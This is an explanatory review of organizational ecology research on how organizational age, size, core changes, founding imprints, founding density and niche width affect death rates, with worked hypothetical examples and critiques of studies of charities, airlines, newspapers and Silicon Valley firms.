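### Do old organizations become fragile?

The death rate might also rise again in old age, and ecologists have two explanations for this. The *liability of obsolescence* arises because an organization commits early in its life to a strategy and structure that no longer fit once the world changes. The *liability of senescence* arises inside the organization, as it accumulates rules, old investments and entrenched leaders that make it less effective.

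Ruef points out that an organization whose surroundings never change can become senescent but not obsolete. Nearly all surroundings change, so researchers have trouble telling the two apart. A department store that closes after 90 years may have had too many layers of management, or its customers may have moved to the suburbs, or both.

The best-known evidence that aging can endanger organizations is a 1994 study by David Barron, Elizabeth West and Hannan of credit unions (savings and loan cooperatives) in New York City between 1914 and 1990. Among credit unions of the same size, older ones were more likely to fail. Sorting by hidden differences is unlikely to have caused this, because it tends to lower the death rate with age.

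*Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, separates the age of an organization from the age of its template, the design it follows. A commune that opened in 1850 using a template from 1825 would be a new organization with an old template. The study found strong evidence both that communes became less likely to fail as they matured and that they deteriorated as they aged. Both can be true if people learn how to run a commune in its first few years, while the rules and grudges that weaken it build up over decades. Templates gained acceptance as they got older, though there was weaker evidence that they also became obsolete.

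*Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age Dependence in Organizational Life Chances* (2015) argues that earlier attempts to derive all the curves from a single theory had not dealt with obsolescence properly. It builds on the most recent of those attempts by adding drifting tastes. A restaurant that cooks as well as it did in 1975 can lose its customers because they now want something else.

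Some of the evidence for danger in old age is much weaker. Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, concluded that company death rates, roughly like human ones, fall until about 20 to 30 years of age and then rise. For the rise, they used 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, when it began in 1984 but had left it by 2021. These companies had lasted between 13 and 259 years.

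Every company in this sample existed in 1984 and was gone by 2021, so its age at death mostly reflects its founding date. The sample leaves out companies of the same age that closed before 1984 or are still in business. Without them, we can't calculate what share of 100-year-old companies die in a given year.

### The constant death rate of listed companies

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) found that a listed company's yearly risk of disappearing was roughly the same whatever its age. They examined more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, and the pattern held across industries and causes of death. They estimated that half of any group of listed companies is gone after about ten years.

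The estimated death rate depends on whether the calculation includes companies that were still alive when the study ended. Leaving them out gives a rate of 0.099 a year, at which half of the companies are gone in seven years. This half-life is too short because the omitted companies are the ones that lasted. When Daepp and colleagues included them, the rate fell to 0.058 a year, a half-life of about twelve years. At that rate, roughly 5.5% of listed companies would last 50 years even if none became more durable with age.

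These findings conflict with the liability of newness less than they seem to. Daepp and colleagues measured age from when a company's sales first appeared in a database of listed companies, so a family firm that traded for 60 years before listing would count as new. Most companies that list have already survived their dangerous early years, and they are rarely small. Even so, fewer of them died in their first few years in the database than a constant death rate would predict. That fits the idea of a honeymoon, since many companies raise a lot of money when they list.

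As in BCG's figures, "death" here includes takeovers. Mergers and acquisitions made up 45.1% of the deaths, and bankruptcies only 4.5%.

Companies may age even if their overall death rate is constant. Listed companies surely differ in risk, and those differences alone would make the overall rate fall as the riskier companies disappeared. If the rate stays constant, something else, such as obsolescence, may be pushing it up at the same time, or the differences in risk may be too small to matter.

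### Why small organizations die more often

In 1986 Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster gave several reasons for the liability of smallness, which Singh and Lumsden summarize.

Small organizations find it harder to raise capital. A bank may refuse a café a loan that it would give a restaurant chain, so a bad winter that the chain could survive might close the café.

American tax law also gave small firms' owners a reason to sell. It applied a favorable tax rate to the gain from selling a firm, and let large buyers deduct the interest on money they borrowed for the purchase. This explains why larger firms take over small ones, but not why small firms go bankrupt, so it should matter only in studies that count takeovers as deaths. The explanation also depends on a particular country's laws, which can change.

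Government regulation is a greater burden for small organizations, which may have to deal with city, county, state and federal authorities without specialist staff. If compliance costs $20,000 a year regardless of a firm's size, it takes 10% of revenue at a firm with sales of $200,000, but only 0.1% at one with sales of $20 million.

Finally, small organizations have trouble competing for workers. A large employer can offer more job security and a series of promotions, while in a firm of five people the only higher position may be the owner's.

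Another reason, suggested by Levinthal's model, is that small organizations usually have less capital to lose before they run out. They may also depend on fewer customers. If all clients are equally large, a printing firm with three loses a third of its business when one leaves, while a firm with 300 would lose very little.

Hannan and Freeman's theory also implies a liability of smallness, because it holds that large organizations are more inert and that inertia helps organizations survive. A small organization with plenty of money and few regulations to follow should be fairly safe if Aldrich and Auster are right, but Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that it should still be at a disadvantage if its structure is easy to change.

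### How to separate size from age

New organizations are usually small, so a liability of smallness can look like a liability of newness. In the following invented population, 15% of small firms and 5% of large firms die each year, regardless of age.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Deaths in a year | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 900 | 100 | 140 | 14% |
| Old | 400 | 600 | 90 | 9% |

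Young firms die more often than old firms, but only because more of them are small. Young and old firms of the same size die at the same rate.

Researchers usually make this comparison with a statistical model such as:

log h = a + b × age + c × log(size)

Here h is the death rate. A negative b means age reduces the death rate among organizations of the same size, and a negative c means size reduces it among organizations of the same age. In the invented population, b would be zero and c negative. To estimate b and c reliably, researchers need enough organizations that break the usual pattern, such as old firms that have stayed small and new ones that opened with hundreds of staff.

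Researchers also have to decide when to measure size. An organization in trouble often shrinks before it closes. If a restaurant lays off half its staff in March and closes in June, its small size in May is a symptom of its failure, not the cause. Using size at founding avoids this problem, but that figure can be out of date, since a restaurant that opened with four employees 20 years ago may have 80 now. A compromise is to use size a year or two before the year in which survival is measured.

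Freeman, Carroll and Hannan (1983) found that death rates fell with age even after they accounted for size. They also found liabilities of both smallness and bigness, so larger organizations weren't always safer. Among New York credit unions of the same size, however, older ones were more likely to fail. A credit union that grows as it ages may still become safer overall if growth lowers its risk of failure more than aging raises it.

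The evidence for a liability of smallness is more consistent. Singh and Lumsden reviewed studies of many populations and found strong support for it, with few exceptions. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from size itself. A badly run business will often stay small and then close, and making it larger, say with a government grant, might only delay the closure.

The effect of age varies much more between populations, and it depends on when researchers start counting and what they count as a death. We would expect this if age mostly stands in for other things. Singh and Lumsden suggest that these might include skills that help an organization survive, or support from outside institutions. The better researchers can measure such things directly, the less age should explain.

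## Does changing a core feature raise the risk of death?

Older organizations may also be safer because they have stopped trying to change. Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theory predicts that organizations change their core features less often as they age, and that attempting such changes raises their death rate. One prediction could be true without the other. If old charities rarely replaced their main sponsor, but the few that did came to no harm, the charities would be inert, but not because selection had favored inertia. The ecologists' explanation of survival therefore depends mostly on the second prediction.

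### Do organizations change less as they age?

In 1988 Singh, David Tucker and Agnes Meinhard studied how often voluntary organizations in Toronto changed. According to Singh and Lumsden, the study tested whether organizations become more rigid with age, as ecologists expect, or more fluid, because managers with limited foresight keep adjusting to uncertain surroundings. The first results favored fluidity, since older organizations changed every feature more often than younger ones.

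Those results didn't account for the time since an organization's last change. The longer this gap, the more likely a new change becomes, and old organizations tend to have longer gaps, since a charity founded last year can't have gone ten years without a change. Some invented figures show how this can mislead.

| | Young charities | Old charities |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a new sponsor, less than five years after the last change | 4% | 3% |
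| Yearly chance of a new sponsor, five years or more after the last change | 12% | 9% |
| Share that have gone five years or more without a change | 20% | 70% |
| Overall yearly chance of a new sponsor | 5.6% | 7.2% |

The older charities change sponsors more often, but only because more of them have gone a long time without a change. When Singh, Tucker and Meinhard accounted for the time since the last change, core changes such as a new sponsor became rarer with age, while peripheral changes such as a new chief executive became more common.

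Studies of other populations disagree. American business periodicals changed less as they aged. Toronto day care centers changed strategy most often in two phases, in adolescence and much later, when their original strategies had presumably gone out of date. Warren Boeker found in 1987 that semiconductor companies moved further from their initial strategy as they got older, which Singh and Lumsden count as support for fluidity. That seems generous, because distance from the initial strategy can grow while the rate of change falls, as when a company changes a lot in its first five years and only a little after that.

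The airlines in Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, mostly fit the ecological prediction. Older airlines were less likely to cut back to a single product, such as passengers or cargo, and less likely to diversify by buying other companies. (Kelly and Amburgey contrast this with the Toronto study, but they cite only its first result.)

### Do core changes kill?

Singh, Tucker and Robert House had tested the second prediction in 1986, also in Toronto. According to Kelly and Amburgey, organizations that changed their sponsor or the area they served were more likely to die, but those that changed their goals or structure were not. Replacing the chief executive, a peripheral change, was associated with a lower risk of death.

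How well this fits the theory depends on which features count as core. Kelly and Amburgey count structure as core here, while Singh and Lumsden, describing the 1988 study, call it peripheral. If structure is peripheral, two of the three core changes raised the risk of death and neither peripheral change did, which fits Hannan and Freeman's theory much better. The result for goals still fits poorly, because stated goals come first on their list of core features. An unpublished 1990 study of California savings and loan associations also had mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey report that three core changes raised the risk of failure and five had no clear effect.

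Airlines should be a good place to test the theory, because their customers value reliability. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle, and in June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for one passenger. Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985, of which 62 failed or were taken over. They recorded 89 core changes of four kinds: adding products, cutting back to one product, diversifying into other businesses, and selling those businesses. None of the four kinds had a statistically significant effect on the death rate.

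This is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds. Only ten of the changes were sell-offs, for example. If we read Kelly and Amburgey's estimate as the effect of one more sell-off, the death rate roughly doubles, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about 30% to a sixfold rise. They also left out 42 airlines because they lacked data on size. By their counts, 24 of these (57%) failed, compared with 46% of the airlines they studied. They didn't record some of the biggest changes of the period, such as the switch to routing passengers through hub airports.

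Kelly and Amburgey suggest that airlines may have learned to handle change through experience. That would support the idea of dynamic capabilities, in which change becomes a routine. They found that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, which they call *momentum*. But an airline can cut back to one product twice only if it has added another in between, so some of this momentum must have come from airlines reversing a change and then repeating it.

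They also count the airlines' response to deregulation against the theory. Airlines did not make more core changes after October 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and entry to the industry. They diversified less, perhaps because they were putting their money back into flying. But inertia is relative to how fast the environment changes, so an industry that kept its strategies when its rules changed suddenly seems fairly inert.

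The clearest support for the second prediction comes from newspapers. In *Resetting the Clock*, Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) studied 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failure, but the added risk faded over time. A change also made another of the same type more likely, and this effect faded too. Both effects depended on how old the newspaper was when it changed.

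Finnish newspapers were most likely to repeat a change soon after making it, while organizations in Toronto became more likely to change as time passed since their last change. If airlines behaved like the newspapers, old airlines might have changed less often partly because many had gone a long time without a change, and not only because they were old. Kelly and Amburgey couldn't check this because they counted each airline's past changes but not the time since the last one.

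### The content of a change and the process of changing

In 1995 William Barnett and Glenn Carroll proposed studying two effects of a change separately. The *content* effect is the difference between having the new feature and having the old one. The *process* effect comes from the work of switching, such as learning new routines and finding new suppliers. The process effect is usually harmful, while the content effect can be good or bad, depending on the managers' judgment and luck. Adaptation theorists mostly write about content and ecologists about process, so both could be right about the same change.

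For example, suppose that 10% of weekly newspapers die each year, and that becoming a daily eventually lowers the rate to 8%. The switch adds 12 percentage points to the death rate in its first year, six in the second, three in the third, and so on.

| Years after the switch | Survivors per 100 that switched | Survivors per 100 that stayed weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 61 | 73 |
| 5 | 51 | 59 |
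| 10 | 33 | 35 |
| 15 | 22 | 21 |

From the fourth year on, the newspapers that switched are less likely to die in a given year than those that didn't. But so many die early that their overall survival takes 13 years to catch up. A researcher who stopped after five years would conclude that switching was a mistake, and an owner who needed the newspaper to last only five years would be right to avoid it.

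This may help explain why the airline and newspaper studies disagree. Kelly and Amburgey counted how many changes each airline had made, so a change from fifteen years earlier counted as much as one from the previous month. If core changes raise the risk of death at first and lower it later, the two effects could cancel out. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett let the effect vary with time and found that the risk did rise at first.

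Researchers can separate content from process by comparing newspapers that were always weekly, newspapers that were always daily, and newspapers that switched from weekly to daily. The difference between the first two groups estimates the content effect. The difference between the newspapers that switched and those that were always daily estimates the process effect, since both now publish daily. These estimates depend on the groups being otherwise similar, and people who start a daily probably have more money than people who start a weekly.

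### How one change sets off others

The cascade model, in which a change in one unit forces changes in others, is a theory of the process effect. Hannan and colleagues begin with the chance, π, that a change in one unit puts a unit below it out of compliance. The expected number of knock-on changes is then:

π × (units it governs directly) + π² × (two-step chains of command) + π³ × (three-step chains) + …

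Suppose a head office has nine departments and π = 0.5. If the departments all answer to head office but not to one another, a change at head office leads to 4.5 further changes on average. If the departments are ranked, and each one also sets rules for all those below it, the average rises to about 37 (4.5 + 9 + 10.5 and so on), because the same department may have to change several times. If each change takes two months, the first organization spends an average of nine department-months adjusting and the second about 75.

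In the model, the danger comes from opportunities staff miss during this time. When Hewlett-Packard was preparing to spin off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive told the units involved to "keep the plane flying". Hannan and colleagues explain that the phrase refers to early pilots, who sometimes became so absorbed in a warning light that they forgot to fly.

The danger may also depend on competitors. General Motors survived a long cascade of changes in the 1920s, and its head, Alfred Sloan, later wrote that things might have gone differently if rivals such as Ford hadn't made large mistakes of their own. Hannan and colleagues suggest that the rivals were suffering from reorganizations too. That is plausible in a fast-growing industry, but a defender of the theory could use the same argument to explain away almost any organization that changed and survived.

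The model may explain why some core changes are dangerous and others aren't. A charity can rewrite its stated goals without changing much else, while a new sponsor may want different accounts, staff and services. An airline that buys a hotel company can keep flying as before. This is a guess, because Kelly and Amburgey had no data on how complex the airlines were or how long their changes took.

The Finnish results fit the model less well. In the model, the risk of death keeps rising until the reorganization is over, because resources keep draining away. Among the newspapers, the added risk appeared at once and then declined. The two would be compatible if newspapers reorganized quickly, or if the recorded date of a change was when most of the work was finished.

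### Do organizations change because they are failing?

In 2003 Hannan and colleagues judged that research on core change and death generally supported the theory's basic ideas. The main difficulty with this research is that trouble can cause both the change and the death. A charity that is running out of money may find a new sponsor and still close, even though the new sponsor did no harm.

This can produce a large difference in death rates even when the change itself has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 charities, 200 are in trouble and have a 30% chance of closing within a year, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. Half of the troubled charities change sponsors, but only a tenth of the healthy ones do. If changing sponsors makes no difference to survival, about 19% of the charities that changed will close within the year, compared with about 8% of those that didn't.

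The bias can also make change look safer than it is. Airlines need money to buy other companies, so the airlines that diversified may have been unusually healthy, which could hide any harm from diversifying. Kelly and Amburgey controlled for age and size but not for profits. The Toronto finding that organizations that changed chief executives died less often is more convincing, because boards often dismiss a chief executive when things are going badly, which should make such changes look dangerous.

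The simplest remedy is to compare organizations that were performing equally well before some of them changed. This should be possible for airlines, which had to file detailed financial reports with the government. Kelly and Amburgey planned to account for performance in later work. But managers often know about trouble before it appears in the accounts. If an airline's largest customer has privately said it will leave, the airline may change its strategy while its profits still look healthy.

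Researchers can also check whether the death rate of similar organizations was already climbing before those organizations changed. If it was, the change probably isn't the whole cause. The fading risk among the Finnish newspapers is harder to interpret. The newspapers may have recovered once they had learned their new routines. Or many of the newspapers that changed may already have been in trouble and soon died, leaving the healthier ones behind. The death rate would then fall even if no newspaper became safer.

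A better design uses changes that organizations didn't choose. If one province required all its charities to adopt a new form of governance and a neighboring province did not, healthy and troubled charities alike would have to change, and researchers could compare death rates in the two provinces before and after the law. Airline deregulation wasn't this kind of test, because it allowed airlines to change without requiring them to, and it altered competition for all of them at once. Even a well-designed study of forced changes would mainly measure the danger of going through a change, since managers who choose their own changes may pick ones that suit their organizations better than anything a legislature would impose.

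## Do founding conditions persist, and why?

If changing a core feature is risky, many organizations should still have the core features they started with. Researchers call the lasting mark of founding conditions *imprinting*. The idea goes back to Stinchcombe's 1965 essay, although he didn't use the word and was mostly interested in whole industries.

In *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), a reissue of part of that essay, Stinchcombe argues that founders can use only the ways of organizing that their society makes possible. His main example is urban construction, which took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution. It needed dense towns, contracts that courts would enforce, guild-like bodies to train craftsmen, and workers free to move between employers. Builders still rely on specialized trades, subcontractors and craft unions. American college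 fraternities show a similar pattern. They appeared in three waves. Black, Catholic and Jewish students started those of the third wave (1900 to 1920) to fight discrimination, and these fraternities still reflect that aim.

A construction firm that opened last year also uses subcontractors, because its founders copied an old form and not because of the era in which it was founded. A single organization can keep its original features through inertia alone, but an industry keeps them for centuries only if new firms copy them.

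### What counts as an imprint

In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting as a process with three parts. An organization is unusually open to influence for a brief period, takes on features that reflect its surroundings during that period, and keeps those features even after the surroundings change a lot.

Suppose a brewery opens during a barley shortage and brews with rice. If it still uses rice forty years later, when barley is cheap, that is an imprint. If barley is still scarce, the brewery is responding to present conditions. If it began with barley and moved gradually to rice over thirty years, its use of rice isn't an imprint either, because it didn't form during a brief sensitive period.

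Imprints are easy to confuse with the effects of age. A bank that opened in 1935 and was very cautious in 1995 might have learned caution from the Depression, or sixty-year-old banks might all be cautious. A bank that opened in 1955 could be compared with it at the same age, but banking changed between 1995 and 2015, so any difference between the two might reflect that change rather than when they were founded.

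### Three reasons an old feature might last

Stinchcombe thought a feature from an organization's founding might last because it still works. A building site needs each trade for only a few weeks, so hiring plumbers and roofers separately probably makes about as much sense now as it did in 1700.

People may also defend the feature out of interest or habit. Electricians whose union controls entry to their trade have good reason to oppose a builder who wants to train general workers. Stinchcombe thought usefulness and vested interests had both helped preserve craft organization in construction.

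Finally, the organization may have no competitor that does things better. A town's only ferry company can keep a clumsy ticketing system from the 1950s because its passengers have no other way to cross.

Researchers can test these explanations by looking at what happens when conditions change. Suppose factory-made houses made general workers much cheaper than craftsmen. If builders had kept the craft system only because it worked, old and new firms should both drop it. If vested interests were protecting it, old firms should keep it longer than new ones, which have no established workforce to object. If the ferry company's ticketing system has survived for lack of competition, it should improve soon after a second ferry company arrives.

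### Founders' plans in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies looked for imprints in individual organizations. Its researchers chose Silicon Valley technology companies that had at least ten employees and were no more than about ten years old. They asked a founder of each company whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive about the company at present.

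The answers differed on three points: what would keep employees at the company, what to look for in recruits, and how to control the work (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001, *Labor Pains*). The options the researchers identified could combine in 36 ways, but five combinations were especially common. The table shows the models of 156 founders, and how many of the same companies' chief executives had the same model as the founder when the researchers visited (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*).

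| Model | Why employees stay | What recruits need | Means of control | Founders | Chief executives with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
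| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of these | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

(The engineering count may be too high. When an answer was unclear, the researchers used default options that together make up the engineering model.)

Founders seem to have taken these models partly from their surroundings. The star model resembles academic science, and about 42% of the medical technology and research companies began with it or something close to it, compared with under 2% of the other companies.

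The founder and the current chief executive were in the same row of the table at 60% of the companies. If their models had been unrelated, about 30% would have matched by chance. But many of these chief executives were founders themselves, so the match is weaker evidence of an imprint that outlasts the founder. Among companies that supplied data on staff turnover, 57% of those still led by a founder had kept every part of the original model, compared with 23% of those with a new leader.

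The evidence from the companies' structure is better. Baron and colleagues report that the founder's model predicted how many managers and administrators a company had several years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. If founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present, chief executives' descriptions of the present should have predicted those numbers at least as well, so this result makes such adjustment less likely. *The road taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) had already found that early choices strongly shaped the later employment systems of the first 100 companies.

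### What happened when companies changed the model

Companies that had changed their founder's model lost more employees. In the simplest version of the 2001 analysis, a typical company with an unchanged model lost about 7% of its staff a year, and one that had changed on all three points lost about 21%. (Baron and colleagues put the gap at only 3.9 percentage points. They had analyzed the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the two roots when they should have squared each root first.)

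Most of the extra departures seem to have been among the longest-serving employees, which fits Stinchcombe's point about vested interests. People who joined a company because it felt like a family have more to lose from a new rulebook than recent hires do. However, the researchers didn't know when each company changed its model, so some companies may have changed because people were already leaving.

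The 2006 study followed the companies until June 2001 and counted only failures that came after the sampling, so the failures couldn't have caused the changes. The sale of a company counted as a failure only if reports at the time described the company as unsuccessful. Of 154 companies, 28 failed. Companies that had changed their model failed at about three times the rate of those that had not, after controls for industry, revenue and several other factors.

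This estimate is rough because there were so few failures, and the 95% range runs from about 1.2 to 9 times. Hannan and colleagues also found that bringing in an outsider as chief executive had no clear effect if the model stayed the same, and they concluded that changing the model is more disruptive. But only 18 companies brought in an outsider and kept their model, and the range for them runs from a fall in risk of more than 80% to nearly a fivefold rise, so replacing the chief executive could be just as dangerous.

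None of the eleven companies that began with the commitment model failed, but this could be chance. If each had the sample's average 18% chance of failing, all eleven would survive about one time in nine.

Hidden trouble could still explain some of the link between change and failure, as with the charities that found new sponsors. The researchers looked for causes of the changes and found no clear predictors apart from industry, revenue and age, which they had already taken into account. That makes hidden trouble somewhat less likely, but the data wouldn't show whether a founder was privately losing faith in the product.

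### Crowding at founding

Carroll and Hannan argued in a 1989 article that organizations founded when density is high have higher death rates for the rest of their lives, an effect called *density delay*. In a crowded market, founders have to spend money and time competing for customers instead of building good routines. Established competitors may also have taken the best customers, which pushes newcomers into poorer parts of the market, where they learn skills of little use elsewhere.

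The model adds one term to the usual equation for death rates:

μ = exp(c + θ₁N + θ₂N² + θ₃F), with θ₃ > 0

As before, N is the current number of organizations, which changes every year. F is the number that existed when the organization began, so it stays fixed for that organization's life.

Suppose θ₃ is 0.002. One brewery opened when there were 50 others, and another when there were 250. Even if they now face the same competitors, the second has a death rate about 1.5 times as high (e^(0.002 × 200) = e^0.4). If the yearly rates are 8% and 12%, about 19 of every 100 breweries like the first survive twenty years, compared with about 8 like the second.

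This could help explain why many populations shrink after reaching a peak instead of leveling off. Organizations founded near the peak would keep dying at a high rate long after the crowding had eased. But according to the Max Planck Institute's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*, density at founding usually explains only part of such declines. The institute describes a study of motorcycle makers in four countries that also tested the prediction that newcomers do better when established firms have to divide their competitive efforts among several generations of entrants. The results supported this in Germany, Britain and the United States, but not in Australia.

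Oertel (2014), in *Density imprints and organisations' survival chances*, says that studies of several industries strongly support density delay, but that some found no effect. *The consequents of organizer ecologies* says a growing number of studies do not support it, and proposes amending the theory to include people still trying to start an organization. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), describing a model of this kind, reports that the researchers suspect crowding at founding sometimes improves survival. That seems plausible for an organizational form that is still gaining legitimacy.

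### Do imprints fade?

One objection is that people can drop or rework what they inherit. In a 2007 study of the Paris Opera, the sociologist Victoria Johnson argued that a new organization doesn't simply take its form from its surroundings. The poet Pierre Perrin, who obtained permission from Louis XIV to start the Opera in 1669, combined two existing models, a royal academy like the learned bodies the king supported and a commercial theater that sold tickets. Perrin needed the king's approval, so the design reflected both his own ideas and the king's interests.

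If founders choose which parts of their surroundings to use, two organizations that begin in the same city and year can carry different imprints, as the Silicon Valley companies did. We then also need a separate explanation for why later managers kept what the founder chose. The Opera outlived the French monarchy, and the state still funds it. That funding could be seen as an imprint more than 350 years old, or a public subsidy could be seen as too different from a royal privilege to count as the same feature. To settle this, researchers would have to define the feature in advance, as they would with an organization's core.

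Founders' plans, at least, can fade quickly. Of the 86 Silicon Valley companies that began with one of the five main models, 46 (53%) had a chief executive with the same model when the researchers visited. The companies were typically about six years old, so roughly 10% of those still using their original model lost it each year. At that rate, only about one company in 200 would keep its original model for fifty years. Features that last for centuries must either become much harder to lose as an organization ages or depend on new organizations copying them.

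Marquis and Tilcsik suggest that organizations can have further sensitive periods after founding, such as a merger or a crisis, and that each may add lasting features to the old ones. Old features can also acquire uses that the founders didn't plan. In 2010 Marquis and Zhi Huang argued that American banks that had to manage scattered branches because of conditions at their founding developed skills that later helped them take over other banks.

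The effect of a hard start can also seem to fade because the most fragile organizations die first, even if none has recovered. In 1996 Anand Swaminathan proposed a "trial by fire" in which organizations founded in harsh conditions die faster at first, but the survivors are later less likely to die than organizations that had an easy start. Researchers who average death rates over the whole lifespan could miss both effects.

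### Why selection needs lasting differences

Imprinting matters to ecologists because it gives selection lasting differences to act on. Suppose half of a cohort of breweries start with careful bookkeeping and fail at 5% a year, and the other half start without it and fail at 15%. If the difference is permanent, the careful breweries make up 90% of the survivors after twenty years. If it disappears after five years because all the breweries develop similar habits, their share rises to 64% and stays there.

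Founders may have chosen these lasting features deliberately, and Yang and Aldrich found that founders' later efforts also affect survival. Imprinting therefore doesn't make effort irrelevant, but a founder's effort can have effects decades later that she didn't intend. A founder who kept large reserves in 1935 to get through the Depression may have saved her bank from the 2008 crisis.

Imprinting can also leave organizations without differences for selection to act on. If every brewery founded in the 1990s borrowed heavily because loans were cheap, there may be no debt-free breweries for selection to favor when interest rates rise.

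## When does selection favour specialists, and when generalists?

A founder also has to decide how wide a range of customers or resources the organization will depend on. Ecologists call this range the organization's *niche width*. A brewery that makes only sour beer is a *specialist*, with a narrow niche, while a drinks company that sells lager, cider and lemonade to supermarkets, bars and airlines is a *generalist*, with a wide one.

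In their 1977 article, Hannan and Freeman assumed that an organization with a wide niche, one that copes with many conditions, does less well in any one of them than an organization built for that condition. Generalists also tend to keep *excess capacity*, meaning resources they don't need at the moment. A manufacturer may employ lawyers in years when nobody is suing it. A hospital may have a pediatrician attend births that a midwife could handle alone, because occasionally the mother and the baby both need help at once. On an ordinary day, this capacity would probably look wasteful. Whether it is worth keeping depends on how often conditions change and how long they stay changed.

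### Short and long spells

Hannan and Freeman thought it too simple to assume, as most people would, that steady conditions favour specialists and changeable ones favour generalists because generalists spread their risks. They borrowed a model from the biologist Richard Levins that separates *variability*, how widely conditions fluctuate, from *grain*, the pattern of the fluctuations. Conditions are *fine-grained* if each spell is short compared with an organization's life, and *coarse-grained* if spells are long. Hannan and Freeman thought demand for a product usually varies in a fine-grained way, while changes in the law are more often coarse-grained.

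Suppose a seaside town is full of tourists 70% of the time (state A) and has almost none the other 30% (state B). A seafood grill that caters to tourists scores 0.9 for performance in state A and 0.1 in state B. A diner with a long menu scores 0.6 in both.

If tourists come and go from week to week, the grill can live through the bad weeks on what it earned in the good ones, so only its average matters. Levins's model weights each score by how often its state occurs and adds the results:

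Grill: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Diner: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.60

The grill does better. But if an oil spill can keep tourists away for three years, the grill may close long before they return. For long spells the model therefore multiplies the scores, which makes a very low score do much more damage:

Grill: 0.9^0.7 × 0.1^0.3 ≈ 0.47

Diner: 0.6^0.7 × 0.6^0.3 = 0.60

The diner does better when spells are long. With short spells, the grill beats the diner if tourists are in town more than 62.5% of the time, but with long spells that threshold rises to about 82%.

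The result also depends on how much the two states' demands differ. Suppose the town has a lunch counter for local workers, which scores 0.1 when tourists are around and 0.9 when they aren't. If tourists and locals like similar food, a diner can serve both groups fairly well, and its score of 0.6 is better than the 0.5 halfway between the two specialists. Levins called all the possible pairs of scores a *fitness set*, which is *convex* in this case. If the two groups want very different food, the diner will score below halfway, say 0.48, and the set is *concave*. The table shows how often tourists have to be in town for the diner to beat both specialists.

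| Diner's score in both states | Short spells | Long spells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (convex) | 37.5% to 62.5% of the time | 18% to 82% of the time |
| 0.48 (concave) | Never | 29% to 71% of the time |

Surprisingly, one of the specialists always wins when conditions keep switching between very different states, even if nobody can predict the next switch. Hannan and Freeman argue that a generalist would spend most of its time and energy rearranging itself and have little left for its actual work, while a specialist can keep its structure and wait for better times.

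A lot depends on whether one adds the scores or multiplies them, and the choice is less obvious than it looks. An organization has to survive short bad spells as well as long ones, and short spells average out only if its savings last until the next good one. The same six-month slump could therefore be fine-grained for a restaurant with two years' savings and coarse-grained for one with two months'. Hannan and Freeman admitted that averaging was only one hypothesis, and that selection might depend on some minimum level of fitness instead. *A Niche Width Model of Optimal Specialization* (Bruggeman and Nualláin, 2000) went further and argued that the theory doesn't need the distinction between fine and coarse grain at all.

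### Restaurants in 18 California cities

Freeman and Hannan (1983), in *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, tested the theory on restaurants in 18 California cities, chosen to differ as much as possible in variability and grain. They looked at how much demand varied from month to month and whether it came in spikes. They counted a restaurant as a specialist if its menu was short and concentrated on one type of food. About 14% of the restaurants closed during the study.

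Freeman and Hannan assumed that the fitness set was concave. The table compares their predictions with those of earlier organization theory, as Singh and Lumsden describe them.

| Fluctuations in demand | Favored according to Freeman and Hannan | Favored according to earlier theory |
|---|---|---|
| Small, in short spells | Specialists | Specialists |
| Small, in long spells | Specialists | Specialists |
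| Large, in short spells | Specialists | Generalists |
| Large, in long spells | Generalists | Generalists |

The results supported the model strongly where fluctuations were coarse-grained, but only weakly where they were fine-grained. Earlier theory could also explain the strong results, because the two theories disagree only about large fluctuations in short spells, which are fine-grained. Singh and Lumsden were more favorable. They judged that the available data agreed with Freeman and Hannan's predictions, but wanted studies of other populations that compared the two theories directly.

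In 1987 Herriott objected that Freeman and Hannan had misread their own model. He argued that when fluctuations are large and long and the fitness set is concave, the model favors a mixture of different specialists, which biologists call *polymorphism*, over generalists. Freeman and Hannan replied that restaurants are simple organizations, in which polymorphism is unlikely, so generalists should do better. They accepted that a multinational conglomerate might be different.

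Suppose one company in the seaside town puts three-quarters of its money into seafood grills and a quarter into lunch counters, and restores this balance after every spell. It scores 0.7 when tourists are in town and 0.3 when they aren't, which gives about 0.54 in the long run, compared with the diner's 0.48. But if the grills and lunch counters have separate owners who don't share money, the grills score 0.47 and the lunch counters 0.19, so the diner beats them both.

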